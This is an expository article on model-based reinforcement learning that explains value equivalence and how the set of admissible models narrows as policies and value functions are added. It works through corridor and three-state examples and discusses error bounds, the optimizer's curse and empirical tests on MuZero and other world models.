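# How the Set of Value-Equivalent Models Shrinks Toward the True Model as Task Demands Grow

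## Planning with a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The agent acts step by step and collects a numerical reward along the way. The model estimates the rewards and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. Control engineers do something similar in system identification, where they estimate the equations of a machine or process from its recorded behaviour. No model of a complex environment is accurate in every respect, and Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it need not be. For example, a mathematical model of the atmosphere captures the aspects that matter for forecasting the weather. The question is how accurate a model must be for its intended use.

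A model's total error is a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with it. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task (the positions of the agent and key, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open), and the other six track a colour, a blinking bit and two drifting distractors. They made imperfect models by adding random noise to chosen parts of the true dynamics. Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with the model whose noise fell only on the irrelevant numbers, as often as with a perfect model, but in 37% with the model whose noise fell mainly on the relevant ones.

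Part of this result follows from the design, since the planner used only the six relevant numbers and noise elsewhere could not affect it. The size of the gap is still informative, and so is a second task in the same world, where the colour determines which of two goals is active and the other goal becomes a fatal hazard. Noise on the colour did no harm in the first task but did in the second. Which errors matter therefore depends on the task set, meaning the policies, value functions, rewards or goals that the model has to work for.

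### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe step-by-step decisions. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the expected reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a commuter at a bus stop, the state is the place and time, the actions are waiting and walking, the reward is minus the number of minutes that pass, and the transition probabilities include the chance that a bus comes in the next five minutes.

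The discount factor γ multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the agent slightly prefers shorter routes. Discounting is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

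A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state; "take an umbrella if the sky is grey" is a policy. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

v_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … | the agent starts in s ]

For a commuter who always waits for the bus, the value of standing at the stop is the negative of the average remaining wait, with later minutes counting slightly less.

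The Bellman update takes any function v that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead with it:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

It is the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Similarly, a driver might estimate the trip home as ten minutes to the bridge plus the usual time from there. The function v may be a first guess or all zeros, and need not be the value function of any policy.

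Regret measures what a poor choice of policy costs:

regret of π at s = v*(s) − v_π(s)

Here v*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. If the fastest route home takes 25 minutes and the driver's usual route takes 35, her regret is ten minutes. When an agent plans with a learned model, both values are measured in the true environment, however good the policy looks inside the model. Some papers, such as *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), add up regret over many attempts while the agent is still learning, but the regret of a single policy is enough here.

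### How a planner uses a model

If the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, it can find an optimal policy by alternating policy evaluation and policy improvement. Policy evaluation repeatedly applies the Bellman update for a fixed policy π. This converges to the policy's value function v_π from any starting function, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps bring the error below 1% of its initial value. Policy improvement then switches each state to the action with the highest expected reward plus discounted next-state value.

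Murphy illustrates these ideas with a three-cell corridor that has an exit at each end. The agent moves up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Suppose γ = 0.9, cell 3 is next to the bottom exit, and the agent starts with a bad policy that moves up from cells 1 and 2.

| Round | Action in cells 1, 2, 3 | Value of cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up, down | 0, 0, 1 |
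| 2 | up, down, down | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | down, down, down | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

After round 1, going down from cell 2 is worth 0.9, because it leads to a cell worth 1 one step later, while going up is worth 0. The planner therefore switches the action in cell 2 to down. The action in cell 1 changes a round later, once cell 2 has a value. After round 3 no switch helps, and the policy is optimal. The evaluation step in round 3 also works backward. Starting from zeros, the first sweep finds the value of cell 3, the second that of cell 2, and the third that of cell 1.

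An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not know r or p. Model-free methods estimate values or improve a policy directly from experience, replacing the expectation in the Bellman update with an average over observed outcomes. Model-based methods learn approximations r̂ and p̂ and run the updates with those. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes their basic loop as acting and recording the results, updating the model, updating the policy, and repeating.

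The agent can use the model in the background, to train a policy on simulated experience, or at decision time, to compare possible courses of action. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), planning at decision time adapts immediately to a changed goal but is exposed to the model's errors at every step. These planners often avoid sweeping over every state, which is infeasible when states are camera images. Instead, they sample a few hundred action sequences, predict where each one leads, and start on the one with the best predicted outcome.

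In the corridor, the planner uses the environment only through the update T_π. If a learned model returned the same numbers as the environment at every update the planner performed, the planner would go through the same three rounds and end with the same policy, however inaccurate the model was in other respects.

### Fitting the model to transitions or to updates

The usual way to learn p̂ takes no account of this. It is maximum likelihood: choose the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability, or, what comes to the same thing, minimise

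−Σ log p̂(s′ | s, a)

over all recorded triples of state, action and next state. With plenty of data this drives p̂ towards the true p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policies and functions that the planner will later use appear nowhere in the formula.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to put them in. Given a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, their loss is

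Σ_π Σ_v ‖ T_π v − T̂_π v ‖

where the sums run over Π and V, and T̂_π is the Bellman update computed with the learned model. The agent cannot compute T_π exactly, because that takes the true r and p. It can estimate it, though: for each state in its records it averages the reward plus γ v(s′) over the transitions it saw under π, and it compares that average with the model's figure.

The two losses differ, for example, in a corridor where a lamp on the wall changes colour at every step without affecting movement or reward. If the model predicts position and colour separately, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of a position term and a colour term with equal weight, so an error about the lamp adds as much to the divergence as an equally large error about the agent's own movements. The loss on updates has no lamp term if no function in V depends on the lamp, because the colour then averages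 out of every update.

A model with enough capacity and data to match p exactly would minimize both losses, so the choice between them would not matter. Grimm and his co-authors argue that an agent with limited capacity, which has to get some things wrong, should devote its capacity to predictions that planning will use.

The drawback of value equivalence is that someone has to choose the relevant policies and functions in advance. "The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" discusses this problem and suggests ways to address it, such as using only functions that the agent's own value estimator can represent. A maximum-likelihood model doesn't require this choice, so an agent can use it for tasks that no one anticipated when the data was collected.

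Work on language-model agents has since faced the same choice. The common training target is the next observation, such as the text a website or tool returns after an action. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that the next observation may omit the dynamics that the current decision depends on. In their procedure, the agent first states what it needs to understand before acting, and the training targets come from recorded transitions relevant to those needs. They report that this gives a more effective learning signal than predicting the next observation.

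### Updates, values or actions

A task set can demand more or less of a model. The strictest demand is that the one-step updates come out right:

T̂_π v = T_π v for every policy π and every function v in the task set

Models that meet this demand are called "value equivalent". *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) introduced a weaker demand, which drops the free choice of functions and requires only that v̂_π = v_π for every policy in the set. The model's long-run values must be right, but its individual steps need not be. The weakest demand is only that a policy that is optimal in the model must have zero regret in the true environment.

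The order runs from more information about the environment to less. If the updates are right for every function, the values are also right, because repeated updates produce the values. If the values are right for every policy, the model ranks the policies correctly, so the planner picks a best one. Neither implication holds in reverse, as two faulty models of the corridor show.

In the first faulty model, the lamp never changes colour, but everything else is correct. Let the function f be 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. For the action down from cell 1 with the lamp green, the true update of f is 0, because the lamp will be red at the next step, but the faulty model gives 0.9. The model therefore gives a wrong update whenever the task set contains f. It still assigns the right value to every policy that ignores the lamp, because its movements and rewards are correct.

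If a model gives a reward of 10 instead of 1 at the bottom exit, the values in the last row of the table become 8.1, 9 and 10, all of them wrong. Going down from every cell is still the best policy, so an agent that plans with this model has no regret.

The sections that follow take these demands in the same order, updates first, then values, then actions.

Requiring only that a model lead to good actions constrains its predictions little, as recent work on robots and simulated objects shows. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, studied planners that predict the outcome of each candidate action sequence and score it by its distance from a goal image. At each test state they fixed 128 candidates and ran every one in the simulator to find which was really the best. Then they trained the models further. In two cases the prediction error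 fell by the same 23%. On a task called PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, the better predictions closed half the gap between the model's choices and the choices a planner would make with the true outcomes. On a task of moving a cube to a target, the extra training changed 80% of the choices, but 13% of them got better, 16% got worse, and the rest were ties. Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but the choices improved significantly in only seven.

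This is because a planner only compares candidates' predicted costs. An error that adds the same amount to every candidate's cost, or multiplies every cost by the same positive number, does not change their ranking, as with the tenfold reward in the corridor. In the starting models, a constant shared by all candidates at a given state accounted for 35% to 83% of the variance in cost errors. Lu and colleagues isolated the remaining error, which can reorder candidates, and found that reductions in it correlated more strongly with improvements in choices than reductions in total prediction error did (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.61).

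The remaining errors can still mislead the planner. A sampling planner narrows its search around the most promising candidates, so those in its last round are mostly close in value, and it tends to pick the one whose value the model overestimates most. A model can therefore easily meet the demand on actions where one course of action is far better than the others, but fail it where several are almost equally good. The demand also grows with the number of choices it covers. One choice reveals little about the transition probabilities, but an agent that accepts many different goals has to choose well for each of them.

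## How each added policy or value function narrows the set of models

The demand on one-step updates is the strictest, and the easiest to analyse because each update is a linear function of the model's rewards and transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give identical updates for every policy in Π and every function in V. Grimm and colleagues (2020) write M(Π, V) for the models that are value equivalent to the true model and belong to M, the collection from which the agent can choose. These admissible models are interchangeable for planning with the policies in Π and the functions in V, so the agent can pick whichever takes less memory or is easier to learn.

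### Adding a test never readmits a model

Each pairing of a policy with a function adds a condition, which a model meets only if its update is exactly right in every state. Two policies and three functions give six conditions, and a third policy raises the number to nine. Any model that meets all nine also meets the original six, so adding a policy or function can shrink the set of admissible models or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. In symbols, if Π′ ⊆ Π and V′ ⊆ V, then M(Π, V) ⊆ M(Π′, V′). The same is true of proper value equivalence, a weaker requirement on long-run values, although Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that its set of admissible models does not generally shrink to a single model.

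Models in the set must match the true model's updates, so the true model stays in the set however many policies and functions the task set contains, as long as M contains it. The set also shrinks if M gets smaller, for example if the agent considers only deterministic models.

If the task set contains all policies and all functions, M(Π, V) contains only the true model, or nothing if M did not contain the true model. For the policy that always chooses action a and the function that is zero everywhere, the update in state s is the reward r(s, a), so an admissible model must have the right reward. For the same policy and the function that is 1 in state s′ and 0 elsewhere, the update is r(s, a) + γ p(s′ | s, a), so if γ is not zero, the model must also have the right probability of moving to s′. Repeating the argument for every state, action and next state determines the whole model.

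This argument uses only one policy per action, one function per state, and the zero function. The infinitely many other policies and functions are redundant.

### A triangle, a line and a point

Suppose an environment has three states and the agent already knows the rewards. Testing a model on a function then only checks the function's expected value at the next state. For one state and action, let the true probabilities of the three next states be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

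A model of this state–action pair consists of three non-negative numbers that sum to one. All such triples form a triangle. Each corner assigns probability one to a single next state, and the other points are mixtures. Before any test, every point of the triangle is admissible.

We now add the function v = (10, 4, 0). Its true expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2, so a model passes if 10 times its first probability plus 4 times its second equals 6.2. These models form a straight line across the triangle. The line meets the triangle's edges at (0.62, 0, 0.38) and about (0.367, 0.633, 0). The first of these two models assigns zero probability to the second state, and the other does so for the third state, but both give the right expected value.

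Finally, add the indicator of the third state, (0, 0, 1). Its true expected value is 0.2, the probability of the third state.

| Model | Expected value of (10, 4, 0) | Expected value of (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the truth | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.52, 0.25, 0.23) | 6.2 | 0.23 |
| (0.62, 0, 0.38) | 6.2 | 0.38 |
| (0.367, 0.633, 0) | 6.2 | 0 |

The second value function adds a second line, where the third probability is 0.2. The two lines cross at one point, which is the true model. In an environment with four states, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and three functions are needed instead of two. The first leaves a flat slice of the tetrahedron, the second leaves a line, and the third leaves a point.

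How far v narrows the set also depends on the collection M. If M contains only deterministic models, the only candidates are the three corners, where v has the values 10, 4 and 0. These values all differ, so v alone identifies the right corner in a deterministic environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, an agent's estimates of long-run reward for a single goal are enough to determine the transition probabilities, for almost every choice of reward function.

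### Which functions add a constraint

Suppose the next function after v is (20, 8, 0), which is twice v. Every model on the line gives it the correct expected value, 12.4, so the new test removes none of them. The same is true of any weighted sum of functions already in V, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. For example, a model that gives the right expected values for v and w also gives the right one for 3v − 2w. The span of V is the set of all weighted sums of its functions. Grimm and colleagues prove that testing a model on V is equivalent to testing it on the whole span of V, so a new function can remove models only if it lies outside that span.

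A new value function can lie outside the span of the old ones and still add no constraint. For example, (11, 5, 1) is linearly independent of v, but it equals v plus 1 in every state. Adding 1 everywhere raises the expected value by exactly 1 under any model, since probabilities sum to one, so every model on the line also gives the correct expected value for the new function. When the agent knows the rewards, a new function adds a constraint only if it is not a weighted sum of the old functions plus a constant.

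The proof in the 2020 paper also has a gap when the agent does not know the rewards. It treats the update of a weighted sum of functions as the weighted sum of their updates, but the two can differ when the weights don't sum to 1, because each update contains the reward once. For example, let γ = 0.9 and let the true reward in the example be 0. The true update of v is 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.58. A model that predicts the second state with certainty and a reward of 1.98 gives 1.98 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.58, which matches. For 2v, the true update is 11.16, but the model gives 9.18. The claim holds if the agent knows the rewards, or if the zero function is in the task set, because the update of the zero function is the reward itself.

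The span is useful for agents that cannot store a separate value for every state. Many of these agents represent value functions as weighted sums of d fixed features of the state. There are infinitely many such functions, but the task set needs only the d features. For example, an agent might group states into clusters and give every state in a cluster the same value. For that agent, two models are equally good if they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving from each state to each cluster, even if they differ on which state within a cluster comes next.

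### Which policies add a constraint

Policies can be combined more freely than value functions. The Bellman update in a state depends on the policy only through its action probabilities in that state, so the weights in a combination of policies can differ from one state to the next. Grimm and colleagues call the set of these combinations the pointwise span. In the three-cell corridor, the agent can go up or down in each cell, so there are eight deterministic policies. A model that gives the right updates for "always up" and "always down" also gives them for the other six and for every random policy.

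An environment with |A| actions needs only |A| policies, such as the ones that always take the same action. Further policies don't narrow the set of models any more. The policies can also be random. Suppose the actions are up and down, and one policy goes up with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6. Twice the first minus the second goes up with probability 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, so the updates of these two policies determine the update for going up. A similar combination gives the update for going down. This works even if the rewards are unknown, because the weights always sum to one and the reward therefore appears exactly once.

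If there are fewer policies than actions, more than one model remains value equivalent, even if V contains every function. Suppose the only policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin. A model that swaps the two actions' next-state probabilities still gives the right update for every function, because the policy weights the actions equally. An agent that used this model to choose between the actions could always choose the wrong one.

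### Counting what remains

The dimension of a set of models is the number of coordinates needed to specify one of its members. In the example, the triangle has dimension 2, the line 1 and the point 0. An environment with three states and two actions has six state–action pairs, so its transition table has 18 entries. Each row of three sums to one, which leaves two free numbers per row and 12 in total. In general, the set of all transition models has dimension (|S| − 1)|S||A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Batra (2026) starts from the same count in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, a study of how much optimal actions alone reveal about transition probabilities.

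Grimm and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards, and bound the dimension that remains after tests with m independent policies and k independent functions:

dim ≤ |S|(|S||A| − mk)

The numbers m and k multiply because each function produces one equation per policy in every state, so two policies and three functions give six equations per state. Grimm and colleagues show in the paper's supplement that these equations don't repeat one another. The coefficient of each transition-table entry is an action probability times a function value, and these products are independent if the policies are independent of one another and the functions are too. A new function therefore removes more freedom when the task set contains many policies, and the same is true of a new policy when there are many functions.

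The bound needs a slightly stronger condition than the one stated. In the paper, a policy is independent of the others if no state-by-state combination of them reproduces it, so differing from them in a single state is enough. Suppose one policy always takes action a, and the other takes a in states 1 and 2 and b in state 3. They are independent by this definition, and with all three functions the formula gives 0. But neither policy takes b in states 1 or 2, so a model can predict anything for b in those states, which leaves four free numbers. The bound holds if the policies are independent in every state, as "always a" and "always b" are.

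Even then it is often loose. The bound starts from all 18 entries of the transition table, although the requirement that rows sum to one has already fixed six of them. The exact dimension, which the 2020 paper does not give, follows from starting with 12 instead:

dim = |S|((|S| − 1)|A| − mk)

This formula requires that no weighted sum of the functions is constant and that all true transition probabilities are positive. The table compares the formula with the published bound for three states and two actions.

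| Functions | Published bound, two policies | Exact dimension, two policies | Exact dimension, one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, the dimension does not change. Any three independent functions on three states have a weighted sum that is constant, so the third function adds no constraint beyond those from the other two.

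The triangle gives the same result as the column for two policies. Each of the six state–action pairs has its own triangle, so there are 6 × 2 = 12 dimensions. One function reduces each triangle to a line, leaving 6 dimensions, and a second reduces each line to a point, leaving 0. The published bound is still 12 after one function. Letcher and colleagues prove that for an environment with N states, N − 1 goals are enough for almost every choice of reward functions. Each goal supplies one linear equation per state–action pair, just as a function does here, so their result also gives two for three states.

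The bound is sometimes exact. If some weighted sum of the functions is constant, as with (10, 4, 0) and (11, 5, 1), one function adds no further constraint. With two policies, the true dimension is then 6, which equals the published bound for two functions.

The condition that all probabilities are positive matters because a line can touch the triangle at a corner instead of crossing it. If the true probabilities are (1, 0, 0), the expected value of (10, 4, 0) is 10, and only that model reaches 10, so one function leaves a point instead of a line. When the true table contains zeros, the formula gives an upper limit on the dimension. Batra assumes positive probabilities for the same reason when computing the dimension of a set of models that share all their optimal actions.

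A dimension of zero also doesn't indicate how precisely the agent must measure the updates. Suppose the second function in the example were (10, 4, 0.1) instead of the indicator. Its true expected value is 6.22, and no other model on the line gives exactly that value, so in principle it identifies the true model just as well. But the expected value only ranges from 6.2 to 6.238 along the whole line, so an agent whose estimate may be off by 0.02 could not rule out any of the models. A new function that is almost a weighted sum of the old ones therefore reduces the dimension but does little to narrow the set in practice.

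### How many functions a larger environment needs

Four Rooms, one of the test environments in the 2020 paper, is a grid with 68 squares and four actions, so its transition table has 67 × 68 × 4 = 18,224 free parameters. If every next state is possible and there is one policy per action, each new function removes at most 272 of them, so the general argument requires 67 functions.

Far fewer value functions are needed to identify the model when the agent knows something about the environment's structure. In Four Rooms, the agent moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and in a random other direction otherwise, so each action has at most four possible outcomes. Letcher and colleagues prove that if no action has more than N possible next states, then for almost every choice of reward functions, N − 1 value functions are enough when the agent knows which next states are possible, and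 2N − 1 are enough when it does not. For Four Rooms, that means three or seven value functions instead of 67. Fewer are needed because the collection M is smaller, and the agent no longer has to rule out models in which it jumps across the grid.

A planner may also need far fewer functions than it takes to determine the model uniquely. Grimm and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. Both actions always lead from states 2 and 3 to state 1, and every transition into state 1 earns a reward of 1. In state 1, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0), and action b with probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

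In this environment, states 2 and 3 have the same reward and the same next state. If a function has equal values in states 2 and 3, so does its Bellman update under any policy. A planner that starts from such a function, for example all zeros, therefore produces only functions of this kind. Every such function is a weighted sum of a constant and the indicator of state 1, (1, 0, 0). If the agent knows the rewards, the constant doesn't constrain the model further, so the indicator is the only function the task set needs.

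Tests with this function and both actions require a model to have the right probability of moving to state 1 from each state. In states 2 and 3 that probability is 1, so the other probabilities must be 0. In state 1, the model must assign 0.6 to staying there under action a and 0.4 under action b, but it can divide the remainder between states 2 and 3 in any way. Two of the original 12 free numbers therefore remain, one for each action. The exact formula, which would give 6, does not apply because the true table contains zeros. Any model in this set gives every policy its correct value function, and a planner that uses it finds the same solution as it would with the true model.

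## How wrong an equivalent model can be on other tasks

In the three-state example, the function v = (10, 4, 0) left a line of admissible models, which all give the true expected value of 6.2. If the third state is instead worth −100, the function becomes w = (10, 4, −100), and its true expected value is 6.2 − 0.2 × 100 = −13.8. The model (0.62, 0, 0.38) overstates the probability of the third state, so its estimate of −31.8 is too pessimistic. The model (0.367, 0.633, 0) assigns that state zero probability, so its estimate stays at 6.2, which is too optimistic.

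No test in the original task set can distinguish the optimistic model from the pessimistic one, but they lead to different choices if the agent can also take a safe action worth 0. An agent that plans with the pessimistic model correctly takes the safe action, while one that plans with the optimistic model takes the risky action and loses 13.8 on average. Discounting multiplies all these numbers by γ, which doesn't change the comparison.

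| Value of the third state | True expected value | Pessimistic model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| −20 | 2.2 | −1.4 | 6.2 |
| −100 | −13.8 | −31.8 | 6.2 |

When the third state is worth −20, the pessimistic model also makes the agent wrongly reject an action worth 2.2. Such a mistake never loses more than about 2.9 in this example, but with the optimistic model the loss grows without limit as the third state gets worse.

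### The error on a new function

A general rule for these errors follows from the definition of value equivalence. The derivation is original and does not come from Grimm and colleagues. Take one state and action, and suppose that the agent knows the rewards and that the task set includes a policy that always takes this action. Let p be the true next-state probabilities and p̂ those of an admissible model. The model's error on the update of a new function w is

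error = γ Σ_s′ [p̂(s′) − p(s′)] w(s′)

Now split w into a weighted sum of the functions v₁, …, v_k in the task set, a constant c₀, and a remainder u:

w = c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k + c₀ + u

As the previous section showed, an admissible model is right about any weighted sum of the old functions plus a constant, so only the remainder contributes to the error:

|error| = γ |Σ_s′ [p̂(s′) − p(s′)] u(s′)| ≤ γ × Σ_s′ |p̂(s′) − p(s′)| × max |u|

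The error is therefore at most the product of the discount factor, the total difference in probabilities, and the size of the part of w that the old functions and a constant cannot express.

The split of w with the smallest remainder gives the best bound. In the example, w = 11v − 70 + u with u = (−30, 30, −30), so the remainder has size 30. The optimistic model's probabilities differ from the true ones by 0.133, 0.333 and 0.2, or 0.667 in total. Before discounting, the bound is 0.667 × 30 = 20, which equals the model's error, 6.2 − (−13.8). The pessimistic model's bound is 0.6 × 30 = 18, which also equals its error. In larger environments, an admissible model's error can be smaller than the bound, but if all the true probabilities are positive, some admissible models reach it.

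The rule also implies that small changes to a task cause small errors. For example, if the third state is worth −1 instead of −100, the remainder has size 0.3 and the optimistic model has an error of only 0.2.

Errors in single updates add up over time. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, use a standard identity for the resulting error in a policy's long-run value:

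J(π) − Ĵ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [ r − r̂ + γ Σ_s′ (p − p̂) v̂_π(s′) ]

Here J(π) is the policy's true value, averaged over starting states, and Ĵ(π) is its value in the model. The average on the right runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment, with earlier visits counting more. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 in every update makes the long-run value wrong by 10. The updates act on v̂_π, the policy's value function in the model. A new policy or reward usually changes v̂_π, and the task set may not cover the new function.

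Trained networks lose information that their training targets leave out. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, hid four slowly changing numbers in a series of images, behind a more conspicuous distractor, and trained a world model on the images. When the model also had to predict all four numbers, a simple readout of its internal state recovered them well (R² = 0.77, where 1 is perfect). When it had to predict only one value that depended on them, R² was 0.10. As Vakalis raised the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of recoverable directions also rose from one to four. This one-for-one pattern holds only for information that the model does not pick up in other ways. In a version where reconstructing the images captured the four numbers, a single reward was enough to make them recoverable.

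### Actions that no policy in the task set takes

The rule above assumes that the task set tests the action. If no policy in the set takes an action in some state, the task set doesn't constrain the model's predictions for that action there, including its reward if the agent doesn't know the rewards. The error on w can then be as large as γ times the difference between w's highest and lowest values. For w = (10, 4, −100), a model could predict 10 for an action that always leads to −100, which is an error of 110 before discounting. When the task set tested the action with v, the error could not exceed 20.

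The model can also be very wrong about actions that the policies rarely take. Suppose a policy takes an action 1% of the time and the model is right about every other action. An error of 10 on the rare action changes the policy's update by only 0.1, which an agent with noisy estimates could easily miss.

A model that learns from recorded data has the same weakness. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting what is likely to happen under the policy that collected the data and predicting what would happen if the agent chose other actions. For example, if the recorded drivers always brake before a bend, the data contain little information about what happens to a driver who doesn't.

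*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of how a model with a low average loss can mislead a planner. An agent's usual actions lead to a region where it earns a reward of 1 per step. Another action, which it almost never takes, leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The agent has hardly any data from this region, so the model can assign a reward of 20 to a state there and still have a low average loss. The best policy in the model is then to take the rare action every time.

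One remedy is to limit how much each update can change the policy. The new probability of an action must be at least 2 − C times and at most C times the old one, for a constant C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action's probability can rise from 1% to at most 1.5% in one update, and needs at least ten updates to pass 50%. In the meantime, the agent collects data on the action's consequences. The method matched or exceeded strong existing algorithms on a standard set of Atari games.

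Even without such a limit, new data can correct the errors if the agent gathers the data with its current policy. According to *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), such an agent keeps visiting places where its model predicts high rewards, including those where the prediction is wrong, and the model improves there. Agents that learned from another agent's data met unfamiliar states when tested, and their models made larger errors.

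### Why planning makes the errors worse

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans whose value the model overestimates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

For example, suppose a familiar plan is worth 1 and the model predicts this exactly, while 100 unfamiliar plans are each worth −1 and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest predicted value among the unfamiliar plans is about 1.5 on average. The planner chooses an unfamiliar plan about nine times in ten, and then gets −1. With only 10 unfamiliar plans, this happens about one time in five. Searching more widely therefore makes the expected outcome worse, even though the model's errors average zero.

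Yu and colleagues argue that better average accuracy does not prevent serious failures at the points a planner chooses. The effect varies between tasks. Ariq and Ahmad used a learned model to pick the best policy from pools of different sizes. When they enlarged the pool from 8 policies to 32, the normalized regret rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on walker-walk, a simulated walking task, but stayed close to zero on cheetah-run, a simulated running task.

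Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, show that some wrong comparisons between policies are almost unavoidable. They call a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in the true environment. If a set of policies includes every small variation of some policy, as the set of all policies and the set of all nearly optimal ones do, then every model is exploitable on that set unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does or gives them all the same value.

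The proof uses the way a policy's value changes when the policy changes slightly. If the directions of steepest improvement in the model and in the environment differ, some small change raises the value in one and lowers it in the other, so the model and the environment rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. A model that gives every policy its correct value under one reward, like the last example in the previous section, is not exploitable for that reward but may be exploitable for another.

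The theorem doesn't say how large the reversals are, and many may be too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also derive a limit on their size for rewards between 0 and 1. Let δ be half the total difference in next-state probabilities, at the state and action where it is largest, and let H = 1/(1 − γ). Rearranging their formula gives

ε = H(H − 1) / (1/δ + H − 1)

A policy's value in the model differs from its value in the environment by at most ε, so the two can rank a pair of policies differently only if the policies' values in the environment differ by less than 2ε. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, ε is 0.83 and the highest possible value is 10. For the same δ and γ = 0.99, ε is about 50 and the highest possible value is 100. The same small error in the transition probabilities can therefore cause a much larger error in value when the agent plans further ahead.

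### Tests on trained agents

MuZero, a 2020 game-playing algorithm, learns a model that predicts only rewards, values and the agent's own choices of action. This training goal is closely related to proper value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents each on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the returns each model predicted with the true ones. Predictions for the agent's own policy were accurate over short horizons and got worse over longer ones. For other sequences of actions, the error increased as the sequence became less likely under the agent's policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors on the policies that the same agents learned later. Planning with an early model may therefore not find a better policy, because the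 model doesn't give that policy a high value.

MuZero's search normally favours actions to which a separate network, the policy prior, assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model did much worse than planning with the true model in Cart Pole, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance, planning improved on the policy prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. They concluded that the policy prior helps partly by keeping the search close to actions for which the model is accurate. These results come from one algorithm in three deterministic environments, and the planning tests replaced MuZero's value network with random simulations to isolate the model. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) adds that the search averages many value estimates, and that averaging more of them can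 offset their loss of accuracy as the search goes deeper. Averaging would not remove an error that all the estimates share.

Later tests on other kinds of model found similar problems. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies on each of their two tasks and fitted a model to 500,000 recorded transitions. The model ranked these policies well, with rank correlations of 0.96 on cheetah-run and 0.80 on walker-walk. They then trained ten policies per task further inside the model, without updating the model. The real returns fell by 22.4 and 28.5 on average, while the model predicted drops of only 4.6 and 17.5. On average, the training made the policies worse even by the model's predictions, and the model underestimated how much worse.

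Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three published world models that predict future images in a compressed form. Their main planner refines its search over 30 rounds, with 300 action sequences in each, and they carried out its current plan after every round. On a task in which the agent must get through a door in a wall, the plan succeeded in 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, even though its predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

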